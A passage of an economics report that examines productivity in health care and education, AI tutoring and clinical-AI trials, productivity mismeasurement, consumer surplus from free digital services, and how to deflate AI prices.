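The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved about 24 new drugs a year in 2000–09 and about 46 a year in 2015–24. Research spending also rose, but too slowly for the decline to continue. Better knowledge of genetics has helped companies choose drug targets, and regulators have become more willing to approve drugs for rare diseases and cancers based on smaller trials. Some of the additional drugs therefore help few patients or have less certain benefits.

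Estimates of the cost per drug differ by a factor of two. Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen, in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2016), put it at $2.6 billion, including the cost of failed drugs and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Their similar 2003 study put it at about $1 billion, adjusted for inflation. They relied on confidential data from a small group of companies. Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten (2020) used public accounts and estimated an average of $1.3 billion for drugs approved in 2009–18. Their sample leaned towards smaller firms.

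The number of drug approvals is a poor guide to health gains, because a single class of drugs can matter more than dozens of others. The clearest recent candidate is GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, which reduce appetite and which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity. Demand for them helped raise US spending on retail drugs by 7.9 per cent in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive, and ADvancing States' *National Health Expenditure Projections, 2025–34* lists them as a driver of spending growth in 2026.

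The best evidence on outcomes comes from the SELECT trial, which Michael Lincoff and colleagues reported in 2023. In it, 17,604 overweight people with heart disease but without diabetes took either semaglutide or a placebo. Over about 40 months, 6.5 per cent of those on semaglutide had a heart attack or stroke or died from heart disease, compared with 8.0 per cent of those on the placebo.

Doctors would therefore have to treat about 67 such patients for 40 months to prevent one of these events. That would cost $1.1 million at a hypothetical price of $5,000 per patient per year, or $110,000 at $500. The drug has other benefits, including weight loss, but the example shows how strongly a medicine's productivity depends on its price. Hepatitis C treatment quickly became cheaper, with spending per patient falling sharply around 2015 when rival drugs arrived. The largest gains per dollar from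 GLP-1 drugs may likewise come after their patents expire.

### Child survival in poor countries

Health has improved much faster in poor countries, and for far less money. The United Nations estimates that the share of children worldwide who die before the age of five fell from 7.7 per cent in 2000 to 3.7 per cent in 2023. Annual deaths fell from about 10 million to 4.8 million. Vaccines, mosquito nets, treatment for diarrhoea and better care at birth all contributed, as did rising incomes.

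GiveWell, a US organisation that evaluates charities, estimates that the most effective malaria programmes prevent a death for roughly $5,000. If a child who survives lives another 60 years, that is about $80 per year of life, around a thousandth of what Ackley and colleagues estimate for the United States. The comparison somewhat favours the malaria programmes, because it sets the best available use of extra money against the average result of a whole health system, but the gap is so large that almost no correction would close it.

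Progress has slowed here too, with the child death rate falling by 3.7 per cent a year in 2000–15 but by only 2.2 per cent in 2015–23. A growing share of the remaining deaths occur in the first month of life, and preventing those deaths takes skilled staff and equipment rather than vaccines or bed nets. Aid for health also fell sharply in 2025, and the Gates Foundation projected that child deaths would rise that year for the first time this century.

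Because GDP counts a vaccine at what it costs, these health gains don't appear as productivity growth in the countries concerned, except indirectly when healthier children grow up to earn more.

### AI in clinical work

Most studies of AI in medicine measure how accurately it answers questions or reads images, and far fewer measure how using it in clinics affects patients or costs. Some of the strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists examine every scan. In the trial's AI group, software rated each scan's risk and sent most scans to a single radiologist.

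Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 on a trial of AI-supported cancer screening. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings, and screening found 29 per cent more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Follow-up results in 2026 addressed part of this concern. In the two years between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did, but this difference is too small to establish that it was better.

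With 44 per cent fewer readings, each radiologist can cover almost 80 per cent more women. The programme's total saving is much smaller because screening also needs clinics, scanners, radiographers and biopsies. If reading scans makes up a tenth of the cost, the total cost falls by 4.4 per cent, before counting the cost of the software.

Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant built on an OpenAI model in 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The assistant checked clinicians' decisions during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. At follow-up, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better,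 compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover whatever the doctor does, so even a large fall in errors may barely change average outcomes, and a study would need many more patients to detect the effect.

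## What extra education spending has bought

Staff time makes up most of the cost of education, as it does in health care, so the cost tends to rise with wages (the Baumol effect). The results of education are easier to measure than those of health care because most countries test their pupils. Since about 2012, US schools have spent more per pupil and more young Americans have finished school, but average test scores have fallen in the US and most other rich countries.

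### How statisticians measure what schools produce

The United States measures the output of its public schools and most other government services by what they cost to run, adjusted for changes in wages and prices.

If a school with 20 teachers hires two more, its inputs rise by 10 per cent, leaving other costs aside. Its measured output also rises by 10 per cent, because output is measured by inputs. Measured productivity therefore stays the same whether or not the new teachers improve pupils' learning. According to the newsletter article *Measuring productivity in services*, pay makes up about 90 per cent of the net cost of public services, which makes productivity figures of this kind "almost meaningless".

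Britain counts activities instead, as it does for health care. The ONS weights each activity by its cost, and a school's main activity is teaching a pupil for a year. If the school in the example has the same number of pupils after hiring, its output is unchanged and its productivity falls by 9 per cent, even if pupils learn more in smaller classes.

British statisticians therefore also adjust school output for exam results at 16, the gap between disadvantaged pupils and others, and pupils' well-being. The Productivity Institute warns that home life and motivation affect these outcomes too. Changes in marking can also distort exam results. Teachers set the grades in 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic had stopped exams, and grades rose sharply even though pupils had missed months of school.

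Most British public services produced more in 2025 than in 2024, but education output fell slightly, according to the Office for National Statistics. APSE, an association that works with British councils, says in a presentation that attainment and well-being in schools have not recovered.

### Spending, staff and graduation

US public schools spent $10,608 per pupil on running costs in 2011–12 and $16,526 in 2022–23, according to the Census Bureau. Consumer prices rose by about 32 per cent in between, so real spending per pupil rose by about 18 per cent.

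Much of the extra money paid for staff other than teachers, such as classroom aides and counsellors, and for pensions and health insurance. Little went into smaller classes or higher salaries. The number of pupils per teacher fell from 16 in 2010 to about 15.4 in 2021. Average teacher pay rose from about $55,400 to $69,600, which was less than inflation.

The share of pupils who graduate from public high schools on time rose from 79 per cent in 2010–11 to 87 per cent in 2021–22. The share of Americans aged 25 to 29 with a bachelor's degree rose from 32 per cent in 2010 to 40 per cent in 2022.

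Scores at the end of high school, by contrast, have fallen. In 2024, final-year maths and reading scores were the lowest on record, according to WFAE's *Latest round of Nation's Report Card shows 12th-grade math, reading scores* (2025). Some decline was to be expected, because weaker pupils who would once have dropped out now stay and take the test. But scores also fell among 13-year-olds, nearly all of whom were in school in both periods, so a diploma probably reflects less knowledge than it did in 2010.

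### Test scores before, during and after the pandemic

The newest US results come from the long-term trend version of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has asked similar questions since the 1970s. About 31,000 pupils took it in the 2024–25 school year, according to NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026). The 2020 round ended just as schools began to close, so its results separate the decline before the pandemic from the loss during it.

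| Change in average NAEP score, points | 2012 to 2020 | 2020 to 2022–23 | 2022–23 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, age 9 | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Maths, age 9 | −3 | −7 | +4 |
| Reading, age 13 | −3 | −4 | no clear change |
| Maths, age 13 | −5 | −9 | no clear change |

About a third of the 14-point fall in 13-year-olds' maths scores came before the pandemic. The best 13-year-olds do about as well as in 2012, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9- and 13-Year-Olds* (2026), so the fall was among everyone else. What schools teach may be part of the reason, since 23 per cent of 13-year-olds now take algebra, down from 34 per cent in 2012. Among 9-year-olds, the weaker pupils made the recent gains.

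PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, shows a larger decline across rich countries. Average scores fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in maths between 2015 and 2025 (OECD, 2026), though the timing of the declines differed by subject.

| Change in OECD average PISA score, points (approximate) | 2015 to 2018 | 2018 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −4 | −10 | −14 |
| Maths | +2 | −15 | −9 |

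Reading scores fell more in the three years after 2022 than in the previous four, which included school closures. The length of the closures is a poor predictor of the recent decline. In the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, reading scores fell about 21 points after 2022 in Sweden, which kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, but did not change significantly in Costa Rica, where schools closed for around 20 weeks.

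The pandemic may still have had a delayed effect. Pupils who took the 2025 test were 10 or 11 when the pandemic began, and absence has stayed high since. The OECD also points to more disruption in class and less reading of long texts. Part of the decline may reflect less effort. Pupils said they tried less hard on the test, and the share who rushed through simple reading questions and got them wrong rose from almost 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2025. PISA results do not affect pupils' grades, so a fall in scores could overstate the loss of skill.

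The United States did better than most, with fitted ten-year declines of 7 points in reading and 10 in maths, compared with 55 and 45 in Finland. However, too few American schools took part, and Chalkbeat (2026) quotes an OECD warning that the US results may be biased in either direction.

### Learning per dollar

A rough productivity measure for schools is:

> learning per dollar = years of maths learned ÷ real spending per pupil

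In 2012, 13-year-olds scored 41 points higher than 9-year-olds on the NAEP maths scale, or about 10 points per year of age. Scores for 13-year-olds have since fallen by 14 points, equivalent to about 1.4 years of learning. If a 13-year-old in 2012 had learned eight years' worth of maths, a 13-year-old now has learned about 6.6 years' worth, or 17 per cent less.

The change in learning per dollar depends on how spending is adjusted for inflation.

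| Price index applied to spending per pupil, 2011–12 to 2022–23 | Rise in spending | Change in learning per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | +56% | −47% |
| Average teacher pay | +24% | −33% |
| Consumer prices | +18% | −30% |
| Average private-sector wages | +10% | −25% |

Adjusting spending for consumer prices is the right way to measure what taxpayers gave up. Adjusting for wages is better for judging how well schools use staff, because schools compete with other employers for graduates. Adjusting for teacher pay makes the result look worse because salaries rose slowly, but salaries leave out the growing cost of pensions and health insurance. Using consumer prices, about half of the decline had occurred by 2019.

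US public schools cost about 3 per cent of GDP to run. If their productivity fell by around 3 per cent a year while the national accounts recorded no change, official GDP growth was too high by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Scores might have fallen further without the extra money, so these ratios do not show that it was wasted. *What Impacts Can We Expect from School Spending Policy?* (Jackson and Mackevicius, 2024) pooled 31 studies of American schools whose funding changed for reasons unrelated to their pupils. An extra $1,000 per pupil a year for four years raised test scores by about 0.03 standard deviations (SD) and the share of pupils going to college by 2.8 percentage points. The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and a gain of 0.1 SD moves an average pupil past about 4 per cent of the others.

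In *Federal Pandemic Relief and Academic Recovery* (2024), Thomas Kane, Sean Reardon and their colleagues found a similar return on federal pandemic aid: maths scores rose by just under 0.01 SD for each $1,000 per pupil. More money seems to help, but reversing the decline in scores at this rate would take enormous sums.

### What universities charge and what they cost

The price of a US university place can mean the listed tuition fee, what students pay after grants, or what the university spends on teaching. These three measures have followed different trends since 2010.

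The College Board's *Trends in College Pricing* puts listed tuition and fees for in-state students at public four-year universities at $11,610 in 2024–25, close to the 2012–13 level after adjusting for inflation. After grants, the average new full-time student paid about $2,480 of that, down from $4,340 in 2012–13 at 2024 prices. Private non-profit universities listed $43,350, but their new students paid about $16,510 on average after grants. These figures exclude food and housing.

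Neither fee is a good guide to the cost of teaching, because state governments pay much of that cost. Suppose teaching a student costs $20,000 and the state contributes $10,000. If the state cuts its share to $8,000, the university has to raise its fee by 20 per cent even though teaching costs the same. Many states made such cuts after the 2008 financial crisis and later reversed them.

Teaching costs per student have risen somewhat faster than inflation since 2010. One reason is that undergraduate enrolment fell by about 15 per cent between 2010 and 2021, which left fewer students to share the cost of buildings and permanent staff. Students have nevertheless been paying less, and taxpayers and donors have made up the difference.

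The six-year graduation rate at four-year universities rose from 58 per cent for students who started in 2004 to 64 per cent for those who started in 2014. For a given level of spending per student, that lowers spending per graduate by about 9 per cent. However, universities rarely test what their graduates know, and *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (Jeffrey Denning and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the longer-run rise in graduation to more generous grading.

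### Schooling and learning in poorer countries

School attendance has grown faster than learning in many poorer countries. UNESCO estimates that the share of young people worldwide who complete upper secondary school rose from 53 per cent in 2015 to 59 per cent in 2023. Yet 70 per cent of 10-year-olds cannot read and understand a short text, according to a World Bank article republished by eTrade for all.

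Among 15-year-olds still in school, average PISA science scores in 2025 were 337 in Zambia, 335 in Kenya and 317 in Rwanda, compared with an OECD average of 482. The OECD estimates that students this age gain about 20 points in a year of school, but warns against using that figure to convert gaps between countries into years of schooling. Scores can improve from a low base. Cambodia's science average has risen at a rate of 72 points per decade, although it is still only 382.

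The article estimates that sub-Saharan Africa would need to spend an extra $45 billion a year on primary and secondary teachers by 2030 to meet the United Nations' education goal.

Some much cheaper methods have worked in randomised trials. In *Remedying Education* (2007), Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested a programme that hired young local women in two Indian cities to teach basic skills to children who had fallen behind. It cost about $2.25 per pupil per year and raised average scores by 0.28 standard deviations by the second year. A year after the programme ended, the children it had targeted kept a gain of only about 0.1 standard deviations.

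Phone lessons can also work. Noam Angrist, Peter Bergman and Moitshepi Matsheng (2022) found that weekly calls and text messages to families in Botswana during school closures produced gains of 0.12 SD for less than $20 per child. Trials in five more countries found gains of 0.30 to 0.35 SD. In all these methods, the teacher works at the child's actual level, which is seldom possible in a crowded class following a national syllabus.

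### Trials of AI tutoring

An AI tutor could in principle offer the same individual attention without extra staff. The clearest evidence that AI tutors can harm learning comes from a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which about 1,000 high-school pupils practised maths with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that pupils with access did 48 per cent better than those without during practice, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam where nobody could use it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm.

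Unrestricted access to AI does not always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the later result could be due to chance. The immediate gain falls to 0.15 SD when students who admitted breaking the rules are excluded, so some of it may have come from cheating.

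Students who had AI write for them produced better essays on the day but had no such advantage a week later. There were probably fewer than ten such students, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the result of Bastani's trial. Contractor and Reyes also pool 14 other experiments and find an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

The largest university trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covers 7,200 students. Lecturers designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and role-play exercises, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start first. Scores in supervised exams rose by 0.26 SD when each class counts equally. The plausible range is wide, from 0.02 to 0.51, because the trial assigned whole classes and only 44 class-terms from the trial period had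 usable exam results. The trial also cannot show which tools worked.

AI tutors have done about as well as human ones over short periods. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people two practice tests for US graduate-school admission. Between the tests, each person had an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor on a video call, or no tutoring. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points compared with no tutoring, and the difference between AI and human tutors was less than one point. The second test came immediately after the tutoring, so the trial does not show whether people remembered what they had learned.

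*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a smaller trial with 165 pupils in five British schools. Pupils solved 66.2 per cent of problems on the next topic after help from AI and 60.7 per cent after help from human tutors alone. An expert checked each AI message before the pupil saw it, so the trial did not test unsupervised AI.

Results from ordinary US schools are less impressive. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the Khan Academy practice website, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils in the chosen year groups used it in their daily remedial maths sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI.

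Most pupils hardly used the tutor. The typical pupil asked it for help in only 17 per cent of practice sessions in which they made mistakes, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment that built AI help into exercises pupils had to master before moving on, but it found only marginal gains on a delayed test.

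Teachers can get pupils to use AI much more. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI randomly assigned 48 maths classes with 1,763 pupils to normal lessons or to eight weeks in which pairs of pupils used Gemini in half their lessons (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most.

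The LearnLM team equates this gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning. The figure is so large because the conversion implies that pupils in poorer countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year. A six-week after-school programme with Microsoft Copilot in Nigeria raised English scores by a similar 0.23 SD.

### What AI tutoring costs at scale

Northcutt and colleagues estimate that raising a score by one percentage point costs $4.81 with a human tutor paid $75 an hour and half a cent with the cheapest AI tutor that matched human results. At $4.81 a point, $75 buys a gain of almost 16 points, but people with no tutoring also improved on the second test. Human tutoring itself added only about 7 points, so each extra point cost about $11. The same correction applies to AI, so it is still several hundred times cheaper, although its figure covers only the computing needed to run the model.

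School programmes give a better idea of the full cost. Intensive human tutoring in the United States often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year, and the table uses $3,000.

| Method | Cost per pupil | Gain | Cost per 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| General US school spending | $4,000 over four years | 0.03 SD | about $12,700 |
| Intensive human tutoring, US | $3,000 | 0.33 SD | about $900 |
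| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, US | $15 | 0.07 SD | about $21 |
| Remedial teaching, India | $4.50 over two years | 0.28 SD | about $1.60 |

The comparison is too favourable to the software because the $15 excludes the cost of the teachers who ran the remedial sessions. The gain was also no larger than expected without AI, so the tutor may have contributed nothing. General school spending also pays for things that maths tests do not measure. In countries such as Nigeria, the extra cost per pupil is low once a school has computers, electricity and internet access, but the World Bank notes that many places would need serious investment to provide them.

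None of these trials tested whether a school could teach as well with fewer staff, so they provide no evidence that AI lowers the total cost of education. They also don't show whether better design would make pupils use an AI tutor more. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo in 2026 to start automatically during practice, but the full change reached schools only after the Tennessee trial ended.

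## Quality improvements and free services missing from the statistics

Official statistics miss much of the change in the quality of health care and schooling, and may also miss part of the benefit from better phones, free maps and search engines. According to the mismeasurement hypothesis, productivity growth only seemed to slow after 2004 because the statistics left out gains that were still occurring.

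Such errors certainly exist. Whether they explain the slowdown depends on how they changed over time, because:

> true growth = measured growth + missed growth

US output per hour grew by 2.8 per cent a year in 1995–2004 and by 1.3 per cent in 2005–15. If the statistics understated growth by one percentage point a year in both periods, true growth fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per cent, which is still a slowdown of 1.5 points. Mismeasurement could account for the whole slowdown only if the understatement rose from 1 to 2.5 points a year. If the understatement shrank, true growth slowed by more than measured growth did.

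### The output missing since 2004

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculates how large unmeasured gains would have to be to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, US GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion, or 15 per cent, higher for the same hours of work. The unmeasured gains would therefore have to be worth about $8,400 per person, on top of any unmeasured benefits that people already enjoyed in 2004.

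People need an internet connection to use free online services, so the value they place on the connection should include most of the value of the services. Most of the broadband studies that Syverson reviews imply a benefit of $17 billion to $132 billion in 2015.

The largest estimate by far uses a method from Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, which values internet access by the time people spend online as well as the money they spend on it. Syverson values every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage of $21.90, so the average person has $128,400 a year in income and leisure combined. Internet access is worth up to 3 per cent of this, or about $3,850 a year. The total is $842 billion, counting only people with broadband and subtracting the benefit that already existed in 2004. This is less than a third of the missing output, even with such a generous value for leisure.

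The industries that make computers, software, telecommunications and media produced only 7.7 per cent of GDP in 2004. If they had created all the missing output, their output per worker would have risen by 363 per cent in 11 years. Makers of durable goods, the fastest-improving large sector in the boom of 1995–2004, raised their output per worker by 83 per cent over that period. Some hidden gains may have come from other industries, but the computer, software, telecommunications and media industries make most of the products that supporters of the hypothesis cite.

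Syverson also reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 29 of 30 OECD countries, from an average of 2.6 to 1.4 per cent a year. The size of the slowdown had no clear relation to the share of households with broadband or to the size of the technology industries. If the statistics were missing growth from digital products, the measured slowdown should have been larger in countries that used those products more.

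This comparison covers only about 25 countries, so it is less conclusive than it looks. Within Syverson's margin of error, the slowdown could have been up to about 0.9 percentage points larger in a country where 80 per cent of households had broadband than in one where 30 per cent did. The calculation of missing output is stronger evidence, at least for the years up to 2015.

Another test compares total income with total spending on output, which should be equal. If firms were paying staff to make products that they then gave away, recorded incomes would exceed recorded spending. US incomes did exceed spending in most years after 2004, but the gap opened in 1998, during the boom, and unusually high profits explain it better than wages do.

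### Errors in price indexes

David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the official prices of computers and communications equipment in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). They found large errors before and after 2004, but the errors reduced measured national productivity growth more in the earlier period, when American factories made more of the equipment.

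Errors in import prices matter less for GDP. If a price index misses an improvement in an imported laptop, it understates both real spending on laptops and real imports. GDP subtracts imports, so the two errors largely cancel out. Correcting the equipment prices therefore makes the slowdown in US output per hour larger.

Price indexes for the same product can also differ. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) compares official consumer price indexes with those for producers and imports. Between 1997 and 2023, television prices fell by 15.4 per cent a year in the consumer index but by less than 2 per cent a year in the producer and import indexes. The producer index covers a slightly wider group of products, but consumer prices for other audio and video equipment also fell much faster than the producer index.

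The most likely reason is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts more effort into adjusting consumer prices for quality than into adjusting producer prices. For some products it uses hedonic adjustment, which estimates statistically how much each feature, such as screen size, adds to the price. It does this for 36 of the 273 basic categories in the consumer price index but for only three narrow categories of producer prices. The official figures for factory output rely mostly on producer prices.

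For durable goods as a whole, prices rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster in the producer and import indexes than in the consumer one. The error in TFP is smaller, because factories buy mismeasured products too. If the chips a computer maker buys are also better than the statistics show, it used more real inputs than were recorded. After allowing for this, Atalay and his co-authors estimate the missed TFP growth as follows.

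| TFP growth missed, percentage points a year | 1997–2009 | 2009–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Durable goods manufacturing | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Other manufacturing | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Rest of the economy | −0.2 | 0.0 |

With the correction, manufacturing TFP grew by 0.6 per cent a year in 2009–23 instead of falling slightly. But it had grown by 2.3 per cent a year in 1997–2009, so manufacturing still slowed. Outside manufacturing, the official figures slightly overstated TFP growth before 2009, so the correction would change the national slowdown very little.

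This indirect method assumes that the consumer indexes are right, but they could exaggerate improvements in electronics. Prices may also have fallen faster for consumer phones than for the network equipment that the same industry sells to businesses. Atalay and colleagues checked for this by limiting the comparison to products sold mainly to consumers, and found much the same errors.

A different error arises when a new product replaces an old one. When a restaurant closes, price collectors can no longer record its prices, so statisticians often assume those prices would have changed at the same rate as prices at the restaurants still open. But the restaurant may have closed because a better one took its customers.

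In *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues estimate the missed improvement from market shares. If new products offered no better value than the surviving ones, the survivors would keep their share of spending. If the survivors lose share, newcomers must be offering something better, and:

> missed growth ≈ yearly percentage fall in survivors' market share ÷ (σ − 1)

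Here σ measures how readily buyers switch to better value. If σ is 4 and the survivors' market share falls by 1.5 per cent a year, the statistics understate growth by 0.5 percentage points a year. When buyers switch more readily, a smaller improvement can explain the same loss of market share.

Aghion and his co-authors did not have records of every product, so they used US census data on the opening and closing of business sites. They estimate that the statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013, mostly in hotels and restaurants. This is a large error, but it grew little after 2005, so it explains little of the slowdown. In health care, the unmeasured gains seem to have been larger before 2010 than after.

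### Consumer surplus and choice experiments

Many free services never enter the price indexes. Their benefit to users is consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it. If a woman would pay up to $60 for shoes that cost $40, her surplus is $20. GDP includes the $40 but has never included consumer surplus, whether from shoes, clean water or search engines.

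Free products generate no payments to record, so economists have turned to choice experiments to estimate their value. Researchers typically ask each person whether they would give up a service for a month in exchange for a single randomly chosen amount, such as $50. If 40 per cent refuse $50, the service is worth more than that to about 40 per cent of its users. The share who refuse each amount traces a demand curve, and the area under the curve gives the average value per user. For a paid product, the answers measure its value minus its price, because someone who gives it up also stops paying for it.

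Hypothetical answers have no consequences for the people giving them, so *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018) also includes experiments in which participants really had to give up Facebook. Avinash Collis, one of the economists involved, reports that counting the gains from Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth in 2004–17. Offsetting a slowdown of 1.5 points would take about 14 services that each added 0.11 points.

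Erik Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues have since applied the method to AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for one month in return for payments ranging from $1 to $500. The average amount required was $124.50, but the median was only about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year.

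The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* uses a later survey to raise this estimate to $183 billion in July 2026, up 58 per cent from $116 billion a year earlier. The gain since March came from having more users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

The total depends heavily on the few people who value AI most. In March, 12 per cent of respondents refused $500, and the calculation excludes any value above that amount. Extending the same fitted curve to $1,000 would raise the average to about $200 and the total to about $280 billion, while stopping it at $100 would lower the total to about $53 billion.

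### Why consumer surplus cannot simply be added to GDP

The yearly increase in the AI estimate, $67 billion, is about 0.2 per cent of US GDP. Adding 0.2 percentage points to reported economic growth would mix two different measures, because it would include the full surplus from AI but leave out the surplus from everything else. GDP values shoes at their $40 price, not at the $60 the buyer would have paid. Part of the gain from AI may also come with a loss of surplus from search, if people now ask a chatbot questions that they used to look up in a free search engine.

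Adding up the surplus from every product would not solve the problem, because products depend on each other. Someone without a phone cannot use mobile internet, and a phone without internet is much less useful. If people are asked to value each separately, they may include the value of having both in each answer, so the total would count it twice.

Use at work creates another overlap with GDP, since almost half of the respondents also use AI in their jobs. If AI helps a consultant write more reports, GDP already includes the reports that her firm sells. The survey asks about giving up AI altogether, so her answer may include its value to her both at work and at home.

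People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the amount people demand is the right measure of welfare for a product they already have. That is a reasonable choice, but GDP uses the prices buyers actually pay. The economists therefore propose a separate measure, GDP-B, to supplement GDP. It includes the benefits of free and new goods.

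Free services mostly make people's own time more useful or enjoyable, as when a map saves a walker from getting lost. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf count such gains as real improvements in well-being, but not as increases in what firms produce per hour of work. A productivity figure that included these gains would also have to include the hours people spend using the services.

### The price of AI services

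Some AI services do have a price, and measuring their real output requires a deflator. The main candidates give wildly different answers.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) track the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall by 66 per cent a quarter soon after a model first reaches a given score, but by 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

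Official US software prices have risen. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that new AI features may be part of the reason. A price index that does not adjust for these features counts the whole rise as inflation.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics follows the price of the same software from month to month and makes no hedonic adjustment for quality. This works badly for AI, because most improvements arrive in new models that cost about as much as the old ones. If a developer sells a model for $10 and then releases one twice as capable for the same price, the index stays flat because neither model's price has changed, even though buyers now get twice the capability for their money. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026)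 concludes that no official deflator captures the fall in AI prices.

The benchmark figure has the opposite fault. A firm that paid $1,000 for a set of AI answers last year could buy equally good ones for about $77 now. If it instead spends $1,000 on a newer model, deflating by the benchmark cost implies that it gets 13 times as much as before. That is right only if the new model's answers are worth as much to the firm as 13 times as many old ones. For many jobs, such as summarising an email, the old model was already good enough.

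Buyers tend to move on to better models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running benchmark tests stayed flat or rose even as the price of a given level of performance fell. A deflator has to average prices across what customers actually buy, whereas Roodman and Bye measure the lowest cost of reaching selected scores. They acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to AI's market price.

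Zhu tries to build a proper price index from the list prices of text and coding models between January 2025 and July 2026. Prices are per token, which is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. Comparing each model only with itself over time shows prices falling by about 7 per cent a year. After a hedonic adjustment for capability, they fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 per cent. Half of the decline came in two months when several new models arrived, and there was no clear decline in the first seven months of 2026.

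If households in a hypothetical economy spend a constant 0.1 per cent of GDP on AI, the growth that each price index adds is roughly that share multiplied by the fall in the logarithm of the price as measured by that index.

| Price index for AI | Fall in price in a year | Addition to annual GDP growth, points |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score | 92% | 0.26 |
| List price adjusted for capability | 40% | 0.05 |
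| List price of the same model | 7% | 0.01 |

Errors in measuring AI prices have much less direct effect on GDP when the buyers are firms. If a bank uses AI to answer its customers, the AI is an input to its services, much like electricity. A wrong deflator then misstates the AI company's output and the bank's inputs by the same amount. Productivity looks too low in one industry and too high in the other, but measured GDP is unchanged.

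Zhu's 40 per cent is the most suitable of these figures for a deflator, but it is not reliable enough for official use. It leaves out discounts and depends on benchmark scores that may be inflated because the questions leaked into the models' training data. Removing six suspect benchmarks hardly changes the models' ranking, but it lowers the estimated rate of decline by about half or more under two of Zhu's three statistical methods.

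The price per token can also fall while a completed task costs as much as before, because some models use many more tokens to reach an answer. Zhu finds no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. But that test relies on token counts from the summer of 2026 and covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so it cannot show whether the 13-fold figure is wrong.

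## Unmeasured investment and the data-centre boom

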